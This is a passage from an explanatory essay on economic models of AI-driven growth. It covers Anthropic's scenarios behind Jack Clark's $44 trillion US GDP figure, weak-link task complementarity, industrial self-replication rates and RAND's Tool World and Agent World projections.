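| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth accounting gives the same totals. In the substantial scenario, 13.8% more capital, weighted by 0.42 (the average of capital's income share before and after), raises output by about 5.6%. TFP raises it by 3.1%, and higher unemployment lowers it by about 0.5%. Multiplying the three factors gives a total increase of 8.3%. Capital contributes more than TFP in this scenario, and almost twice as much as TFP in the extreme one.

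### How much capital the extreme scenario needs

The extreme result depends on an enormous amount of investment. In the model, the capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times GDP, or some $117 trillion in 2030, so a stock 56% larger means another $66 trillion of capital. Since AI has had little effect by mid-2026, nearly all of it would have to be built in three and a half years, at about $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment. This is roughly half of US GDP over the period and well above the $11 trillion that AI adds to GDP in 2030. It is also much more than Amodei expects. Wachter and Wachter, in a paper on AI investment and growth, quote him as foreseeing "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" of spending on AI infrastructure across the industry.

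The model allows this because it doesn't specify who saves the money. Capital appears when its return is high enough, and part of it may come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of ε is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a model that treated it separately from buildings and other machines might reach the same result with less spending.

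They also report what happens with other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply, ε | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3 (main results) | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| Unlimited capital at an unchanged return | 10.0% | 43.3% |

With no extra capital, output in the extreme scenario would rise only by the TFP gain of about 13%, minus any output lost to unemployment. The lower values seem more plausible over such a short period. Even with ε at 1, the extreme scenario requires about $39 trillion of extra capital, or $11 trillion a year.

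### Growth of 15.4% comes only at the end

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026. That is an average growth rate of about 10% a year over three and a half years (1.40^(1/3.5) − 1). Growth averages between 7% and 8% before the final year, when it reaches 15.4%. In the substantial scenario, growth is also fastest in the final year, at 5.4%, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

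Growth speeds up because AI takes on more work each year. Korinek and colleagues assume that m and d follow S-curves. In the extreme scenario, the share of human work done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 17% at the start of 2029 and 30% at the start of 2030.

If we extend the paper's curves, which stop at 2030, the share would rise by another 12 points in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 5 in 2032, as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over. Savings on each task would keep growing, so growth would not immediately drop back to 2%. But it would fade within a few years, and the economy could not keep doubling every 4.5 years unless AI also took over physical work or found some other source of growth. Most of the boom is therefore a very rapid rise in the level of output.

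### Where Jack Clark's $44 trillion comes from

The extreme scenario became much better known on October 17, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), he said AI could raise US output, now just over $30 trillion, to $44 trillion by 2030.

The number comes directly from the model. Anthropic gives GDP in 2030 as $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all at 2025 prices. Dividing each by its gain over the no-AI path gives the same starting point, about $33.5 trillion. Clark's figure is therefore

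$33.5 trillion × 1.324 = $44.4 trillion.

News reports drew different percentages from it. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that AI could raise output by nearly 50%. That figure compares 2030 with today, so it includes growth that the model projects even without AI. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, wrote out the multiplication correctly but described the final year's growth rate, 15.4%, as extra GDP. The effect of AI in this scenario is 32.4%, or $10.9 trillion. With ε at 1, GDP would be about $40.6 trillion.

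Clark acknowledged that the figure "sounds very outlandish" and defended it by pointing to AI's growing role in scientific discovery. His lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), argues that AI has begun to speed up science as a whole. But in the model behind the $44 trillion, faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030, and nearly all the growth comes from AI doing cognitive work that people do now.

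Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and describe them as a way to compare assumptions, so the $44 trillion figure is not a forecast. When the paper came out in September, Clark expected AI to keep improving very quickly but to spread through the economy with more difficulty. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) placed Clark between the AI experts and the more cautious economists. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Clark predicted growth of 3 to 5% a year, which is between the final-year rates of the modest and substantial scenarios.

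### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the results too low. In the model, AI does no physical work, so robots neither displace any of the 37.6% of workers outside cognitive occupations nor add to output. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. They also leave out further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024.

The effect of AI that improves AI is harder to judge. In the model, research makes people more productive but never makes AI better or lets it automate more. The savings and the automation share follow paths set in advance. Feedback from research to AI could push growth above the published figures, and more than one economist who reviewed the paper thought it might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress. But Anthropic notes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so that scenario's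 inputs already include some of the feedback. Adding the full effect would count part of it twice.

Other omissions make the results too high. The model has no recessions, financial crises or catastrophes caused by AI. It also leaves out the further job losses that would follow if people who lost their jobs spent less. That omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9% and total labour income is no higher than it would have been without AI, because all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The model also assumes that displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in their new one, although in reality they often start with less skill and lower pay. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out that the scenarios don't include political obstacles either, such as opposition to data centres or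 a pause in AI development.

The model also excludes a demand effect that works in the opposite direction, the boost from building data centres. Construction creates jobs and orders for equipment well before the AI inside the data centres makes anyone more productive. Several reviewers asked Anthropic to make this exclusion clear.

In the extreme scenario, the omitted effects that would lower GDP probably matter more before 2030 than those that would raise it. Mass layoffs could reduce spending within months, while it would take years to manufacture enough robots to do much of the country's physical work. Some reviewers thought this scenario made more sense as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

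## Why the slowest tasks limit growth

Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, people do 70% of their work without AI in 2030. Superintelligence could presumably take over much more of that work at very low cost. How rich that would make a country depends heavily on the tasks still left to people. Most products take many different tasks to make, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another.

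Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, σ is the percentage by which the quantity of the first rises relative to the second. If pasta gets cheaper, a household can eat more pasta and less rice, so the elasticity between pasta and rice is high. The household still needs sauce for the pasta, so the elasticity between pasta and sauce is close to zero. Goods or tasks with an elasticity below one are complements.

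The usual formula for combining many tasks has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If all tasks are equally important and Yᵢ is the amount of task i, total output is

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, which the Anthropic model also uses, the exponents both become −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ).

With an elasticity of zero, output equals the amount of the scarcest task. For any elasticity below one, output is zero if even one task is missing.

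### When half the tasks become free

Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy and the amount of each is 1, so output is also 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts for nothing. The people who used to do them move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as many workers and its amount rises to 2. For the free tasks, 1/Yᵢ is zero. With an elasticity of 0.5,

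Y = 1 / (½ × 0 + ½ × ½) = 4.

Output per worker rises fourfold. With an elasticity of zero, it only doubles, because the scarcest tasks have only doubled. In general, if a share β of tasks becomes free, output per worker is multiplied by

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)).

So doing unlimited amounts of half the tasks raises output by only a limited amount. The growth rate depends on how long that gain takes. A fourfold rise means growth of about 15% a year over ten years or 4.7% over thirty. A twofold rise means 7.2% a year over ten years or 2.3% over thirty.

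Weak links, the slowly improving tasks that hold back total output, therefore don't put a fixed limit on the growth rate. If AI took over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, the slower pace that Barak considered, output would grow by 21% a year with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 10% with an elasticity of zero. If the human share halved every six months, output would quadruple every year even with an elasticity of zero. These figures are upper limits because they assume that automated tasks become free at once and that displaced workers are immediately useful elsewhere.

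### Why the last few tasks matter so much

The same formula gives very large gains as the automated share approaches 100%:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output, elasticity 0 | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit from labour | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

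With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by about 2%. Going from 98% to 99% quadruples output, because it halves the number of tasks left for people and lets twice as many people work on each. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much the leftover tasks matter. Besiroglu thinks automation could multiply output by ten or even a hundred while people still do 25% of tasks. By the formula, a tenfold gain at that point requires an elasticity of about 0.4, which is within the range of published estimates. A hundredfold gain requires about 0.7, which is at the top of that range.

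Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, get a much smaller gain from a similar exercise. They assume machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and use an elasticity of 0.3. GDP rises by only about 19%. But they hold everything else fixed, so the people who did that work add nothing elsewhere. If these people moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as those already there, the gain would be 48%, and more capital would increase it further. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from a later article by Jones. Cognitive work is half of all inputs in that article, so getting the same gain requires a lower elasticity, about 0.2.

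### Cheap goods count for less

When tasks are complements, people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheaper. Suppose an economy spends half its income on services that AI can produce and half on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If the output of AI services grows by 41% a year and the output of everything else stays constant, the relative price of AI services halves every year.

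AI services grow by 41% a year, which raises GDP by 17% in the first year. But their price falls faster than their quantity rises, so their share of spending shrinks from 50% to 3% in ten years. In the eleventh year, AI services still grow by 41%, but this adds only 0.9% to GDP.

Something like this has already happened with computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. They take this as evidence that the elasticity is below one.

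The economist William Baumol described the other side of this shift in the 1960s. Wages rise throughout the economy, so work whose productivity hardly improves becomes more expensive relative to everything else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) notes that televisions have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. It also points out that scarce work need not be hard to automate, since many customers still pay for a barista even though machines can already pour coffee.

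### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the weak-links model to explain past US growth. For several sectors, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks that a person could in principle do, then estimate how far businesses had automated each one in different decades. In the private business sector, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines thus took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

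In their model, the switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that point its costs are the same either way. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

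The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks, plus everything unrelated to automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1% a year for private business from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. The formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the actual figure.

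They then ask what would have happened if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never automated another task. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, because the tasks people still did by hand would have limited the gains from better tractors and looms.

These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could explain nearly all of the growth. The elasticity matters less, since lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 would still leave at least 57% of TFP growth dependent on further automation.

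### Two projections

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Output then rises, and the economy can afford more research. People get better at any given task by 0.5% a year, a figure the economists chose to fit the low baseline. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate.

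They run this model at two speeds, both with an elasticity of 0.3. In the slower version, machines improve at the rate they have in US business as a whole. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives higher figures for the faster version, including 13% growth by 2040.

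Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop applying before that date. The years before it matter more for comparison with claims about the 2030s. The fast version reaches double-digit growth around the end of the 2030s, assuming nothing beyond what has already happened in one industry.

The slow version became the better known of the two, partly through an earlier draft. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti reported that output would be only 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. Growth eventually explodes in that draft, but only after 178 years, by a rough calculation. A feedback loop that starts from 1.4% a year can take generations to have a visible effect, even if it is strong enough to produce ever-faster growth.

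Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, these two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

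### When automation leads to explosive growth

The model builds on earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Clancy summarises in the debate with Besiroglu. Suppose inventing new technology requires a very large number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each task takes 1% more working hours every year because innovation gets harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did them can move to the rest, adding just enough labour to keep the pace of invention steady. Automation can continue for a century while growth stays at 2%.

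Explosive growth then requires either much faster automation, with far more than 1% of researchers moving to the remaining tasks each year, or complete automation, which would let a bigger economy produce more research without more people. Aghion and colleagues found conditions under which growth stays steady even when automation is nearly complete.

The case for explosive growth is clearest when machines replace people in both research and ordinary production. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes Charles Jones, who explains that machines can be accumulated without limit and that any number of them can use the same idea at once, so doubling the machines more than doubles output. If only research were automated, the supply of workers would still limit output in factories and hospitals. But complete automation may not be necessary. *Bridging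 Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows an explosion. Even an undergraduate growth model can produce one with innocuous-looking numbers, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. They also think the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But they expect its effects on GDP to come with long and variable delays, and consider growth of 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. In their view, double-digit growth in that period would require five assumptions to hold together:

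1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on messy jobs, services they value for the human contact, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

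The first assumption would be a large break with the past. If automation were the only source of growth, growing 10% a year would require machines to take over 5% of the remaining human tasks each year with an elasticity of 0.5, or 7% with an elasticity of 0.3. Those rates are three to four times the US rate since 1950, and faster than the 4.2% in the computer industry. The calculation again treats automated tasks as free, so the required rate is probably higher.

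The second assumption conflicts with what people have done as computers got cheaper. It may fail even if the first holds, as in the example where AI services kept growing by 41% a year but soon hardly affected GDP. The two assumptions are linked, though, because the more kinds of work AI can do, the less other work there is for spending to shift towards.

The third is harder to judge. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who may not want to consume much more. They could instead spend it on new data centres and factories, which also count towards GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that if owners only built, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. A government could prevent that by redistributing income, but it might not act in time.

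The last two assumptions look less essential. If AI would otherwise produce 15% growth, cyber incidents would have to cut a year's output by roughly 5%, or $1.5 trillion in the United States, to bring growth down to 10%. A burst of double-digit growth also doesn't require explosive technological progress, since Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15.4% with almost no contribution from faster research.

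Treating assumptions as independent when they are linked can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance, would all hold only 8% of the time. The assumptions here are linked because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research as well. The chance of both is therefore much higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

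### Could the bottlenecks disappear?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees and expects robots to match typical human workers at general physical labour by around 2030. AI would then outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth required. Energy and similar constraints would replace human labour as the weak links, and growth would reach at least 30% by 2040.

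Bayesian Investor's argument assumes that METR's trend in software tasks holds for physical ones, for which there is much less evidence. It also treats Jones's low elasticity as the main cause of slow growth. But the two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model have the same elasticity, and one gives 2.5% growth in 2075 while the other approaches 10% by 2040. Most of that gap comes from how fast machines improve, so the forecast about robots matters more than the dispute over elasticity.

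Some bottlenecks exist only because customers prefer people. A cheap and reliable machine tutor or carer might change many minds, especially among families who cannot afford a human one. But suppose people still insisted on human service for 5% of all tasks, and machines did the rest for free. Even with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of zero, output could rise twentyfold before the human tasks stopped growth. At 15% a year, that would take about 21 years.

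New products can also make a task unnecessary. A drug that prevented dementia would end the need to care for confused patients at night, even if no robot could do that work. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and treats inventions as better ways of doing them, as when a tractor replaced an ox and plough. That covers many inventions, but it makes a task that no machine can do look permanent.

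Besiroglu expects investors to concentrate on automating the bottlenecks that hold growth back, because prices and profits will be highest there. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model because new ideas in it improve all machine tasks together instead of the ones that matter most. Clancy replies that firms have always had an incentive to automate bottlenecks. Wages rose and research spending grew throughout the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up.

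Besiroglu answers that a general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and with fewer costly changes to the surrounding work than earlier machines needed. Developers can also expand computing power much faster than a country can train engineers. These are good reasons to expect faster automation than in the past, though they apply better to office work than to rewiring buildings.

Finally, the estimates of the elasticity come from decades of gradual change. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily businesses substitute capital for labour. A review of those studies gives an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive. If half of all tasks became free, the gain would be 2.7-fold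 with an elasticity of 0.3 and tenfold with an elasticity of 0.7.

Coey doubts that numbers fitted to past decades will stay the same once AI changes how people work and do research. For example, in the model, better machines never make a person more productive at a task that still needs a person. But an electrician who wears a camera and gets instructions from an AI system might finish a rewiring job in half the time. If AI helped with most of the remaining human tasks in this way, the weak links would improve much faster than 0.5% a year, and growth could speed up well before machines could do the work alone.

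## Growth when machines build machines and do research

If machines could do every job, the number of people would no longer limit output. Growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines and improve them through research. Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why such AI could cause explosive growth. First, an economy can build AI workers much faster than it can raise people. Second, those workers can also do research, so a bigger economy gets better technology as well as more labour. Third, a quick switch from human to machine work would cause a burst of growth by itself. That burst would end when there was nothing left to automate, but the other two effects could keep growth high afterwards.

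### Why labour limits growth today

An economy might produce $100 a year with $350 of machines and buildings, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's model. If 5% of this capital wears out each year, replacing it costs $17.50. If the economy then doubles its capital but keeps the same workers and technology, output rises by only 32%, to $132, assuming a weight of 0.4 on capital. Replacement costs double to $35, or 27% of output, so an economy that saves 20% couldn't maintain its capital. Without more workers or better technology, investment eventually stops producing growth.

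If machines can do all the work, doubling the capital doubles the workforce too, and output doubles with it. The ratio of capital to output then stays the same however large the economy becomes, and

growth rate = saving rate / capital-output ratio − depreciation rate.

If capital is worth 3.5 times annual output and depreciates by 5% a year, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 0.7% a year (0.20/3.5 − 0.05). This is below today's growth because the formula leaves out improvements in technology. Saving everything would raise growth to about 24% but leave people nothing to live on. Growth could therefore be slow even under full automation if each dollar of output still needed as much capital as it does now.

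Halving the ratio of capital to output to 1.75 would raise growth at 20% saving from 0.7% to 6.4%. Running machines at night would help, and so would producing different things, because much of today's capital consists of homes, shops and offices, which do little to make more capital. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, looks at manufacturing alone. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, a ratio of 2.1 (the note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip). If manufacturers had no wages to pay and reinvested everything, they could grow by 43% a year and double in 1.6 years.

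Erdil and Besiroglu get a much lower ratio, because in their model AI labour can partly take the place of buildings and machines as well as people. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one worker's job costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the saving rate. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from chip prices and a guess at the computing power of the human brain, so saving 20% is enough. At $30,000 the economy would have to save 32%, and at $100,000 it would have to save 75%.

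Growing by 30% a year while saving 20% of output implies a capital-output ratio of about 0.67, a fifth of today's. In the model, the ratio can fall that far because doubling the number of workers raises output by 62% with the same factories and equipment. Doubling the staff might raise output that much in a half-empty office, but it could not in a steelworks running at full capacity.

### How fast industry could copy itself

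*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, makes the opposite assumption, that each industry needs a fixed amount of materials and equipment per dollar of output, however cheap labour becomes. The series aims to find the von Neumann growth rate (named after the mathematician John von Neumann), which is the fastest steady growth possible with given production methods if the economy reinvests all its output.

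Suppose a machine maker with $100 of equipment produces $100 of machines a year. It spends $50 of that on materials and energy and $5 on replacing worn-out equipment. It can turn the remaining $45 into new equipment, so it can grow by 45% a year.

In a real economy the materials come from other industries, which need equipment of their own. If x is the list of every industry's output, the balance is

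x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

For each dollar of an industry's output, A is the materials it uses up, D is the equipment it must replace, and B is the equipment it needs in place. The last term is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. A computer searches for the mix of industries that allows the highest g. The data cover 398 US industries and come mostly from official statistics.

If labour is free and machines run as many hours as they do today, this economy doubles in 1.1 years. Each row of the next table adds one obstacle and gives the continuous growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets.

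| Obstacles so far | Machines used as today | Round the clock, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 61% (1.1 years) | 85% (0.8) | 138% (0.5) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 56% (1.2) | 79% (0.9) | 126% (0.6) |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 51% (1.4) | 70% (1.0) | 120% (0.6) |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 45% (1.5) | 59% (1.2) | 95% (0.7) |
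| People consume part of the output | 23% (3.0) | 32% (2.2) | 57% (1.2) |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. At a wage of $30 an hour, a robot working almost non-stop does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 body pays for itself in six weeks. Even in the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, assuming machines are used as much as they are today. A tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case for computing, though, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

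Mining limits growth mainly because of oil and gas. Lower-grade metal ores would reduce growth by only about two percentage points. But people have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. With machines running round the clock, an economy that switched entirely to solar power and batteries would grow by 45% a year, and one that switched to nuclear power by 50%. Construction delays would lower both figures. The table's 70% therefore looks too high for growth beyond the first two doublings, unless the prices of solar panels and batteries fall well below the 2030 prices assumed in the series.

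Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing until the factory is finished, and this delay slows growth significantly in an economy that could double in ten months. For buildings, the table uses an average wait of six months between adding materials and starting production. That corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders add materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average wait were two years, growth with round-the-clock operation would fall from 79% to 49%, before counting the costs of mining.

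Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. The figures come from a standard model of how much people would choose to save. It assumes a single planner and a safe future. Rivalry between countries could raise saving, while fear of a catastrophe could lead people to spend more now.

The series concludes that anyone who expects slow growth is predicting that full automation will not happen. For physical production this is mostly right, since even the slowest case in the table doubles every three years. But a fully automated economy would still grow slowly if the owners of its machines chose to consume nearly everything they earned instead of saving it.

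### Changing what the economy makes

The economy would not reach these rates immediately after full automation, because capital goods make up too little of present US output. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery is 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction is 20%, compared with 5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this shift would take several years.

The second part of the series works out the fastest path for growth, industry by industry, while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. If machines run round the clock and construction has no delays, energy production takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4 years to double again.

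With an average construction delay of half a year and a saving rate of 50%, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3 years. If output as a whole keeps pace with energy, it grows about 17% a year during the first doubling and about 35% a year during the second. So even under full automation, growth in the first few years might not meet the definition of explosive growth. Raising the saving rate above about 70% hardly helps, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand fast enough to use the money. Scrapping shops and offices for parts doesn't help much either.

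The change would not need a national plan. In a simpler version of the model, a small automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives outside investment. If that investment is 13% of GDP a year, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment roughly a hundredfold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector grows exponentially from whatever size it starts at.

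### Doubling times of months

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman describes an economy that doubles every few months. Shulman starts from how quickly equipment can earn back its price or produce the energy used to make it. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and has, by Shulman's estimate, about as much computing power as a human brain. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours. Solar panels in a desert produce the energy used to make them in about eight months, and Shulman expects further progress to reduce this to about one month.

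A short payback time for one product doesn't mean that the whole economy can double that fast, because the price of a chip covers only a small part of the factory that made it. Shulman points out that TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for that plant and equipment within a year, it would have to charge nearly two and a half times as much, and the payback time would rise from 300 hours to about 730, or a month of non-stop work. TSMC's suppliers would need new factories too, and so would their suppliers. The input-output calculation includes this whole chain and gives a doubling time of six months, even with free labour and machines that never stop. Doubling faster requires better technology, with machines that take less material and equipment to build.

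Forethought makes a similar correction. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks and paying for them in months instead of ten years. After allowing for this, and for savings on human engineers and managers, Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling of robots.

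Forethought also expects a boom before robots take over physical work. AI could watch human workers through cameras and tell them what to do, while people who had lost office jobs moved into manual work. Together with better management, this might raise physical output tenfold. If that took ten years, output would grow 26% a year without any new kinds of machine. The estimate assumes that AI could make every firm as productive as the best ones, which are about three times as productive as the average. The estimate is probably too high, since some of the best firms owe their lead to better equipment.

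Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If robots follow the same pattern and their first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls to about a month after four and a half years. By then there are 2,000 times as many robots, and the economy has already grown enormously. If costs take five doublings to halve, reaching that speed takes seven years, and by then there are 260,000 times as many robots.

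Forethought suggests doubling times of days or weeks in the long run, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Shulman makes the same comparison with algae and duckweed. Physics therefore allows very fast copying, but nobody knows how to build an industrial economy from anything like these organisms. Shulman accepts that larger organisms usually reproduce more slowly, but he attributes this mostly to scarce food and long childhoods, and points out that a trained AI system can simply be copied.

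The limited supply of energy would eventually stop this growth on Earth. By Shulman's figures, about 20,000 times as much solar energy reaches the planet as people use. Capturing 5% of it would allow a thousandfold increase in energy use, or ten doublings. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in a decade.

### RAND's two worlds

Much slower growth is possible even when AI can replace every worker. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two futures for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job, including research, and their number depends on how much computing power the economy buys. Sytsma simulated each future 1,000 times with different assumptions.

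| | Growth a year, average of all runs | Growth a year, median run |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster and ends up 3.6 times as large as Tool World. These two figures seem inconsistent, because an economy that grows 5.8% a year for 20 years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one that grows 2% a year.

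Both are correct, because a few extreme runs raise the average size much more than the average growth rate. Suppose there are 20 runs, and Agent World grows 3 points faster in 19 of them and 19 points faster in the last. The average gap is 3.8 points. After 20 years, Agent World is 1.8 times as large as Tool World in the 19 ordinary runs and 30 times as large in the last, which makes it 3.2 times as large on average. The median is a better guide to a typical run. A gap of 2.6 points makes Agent World about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

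Agent World usually grows slowly because AI workers can be expensive. Across runs, the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on computing, and the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing supports varies a thousandfold. These two inputs explain most of the variation in growth. In about 2% of runs, AI workers are so few and so inefficient that Tool World grows faster. Once AI systems make up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth rate is more than 15 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. The model leaves out accidents, political resistance and the costs of switching to AI, so Sytsma treats Agent World as an upper bound on the benefits.

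### When research speeds itself up

If machines only make copies of existing technology, growth settles at a steady rate. It can keep accelerating only if technology also improves. AI research may be the first field to show such acceleration, because a better AI system can start work on its successor without waiting for a new factory. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. They also estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least two million researchers.

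More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let E be total research effort. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra effort speeds up progress. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

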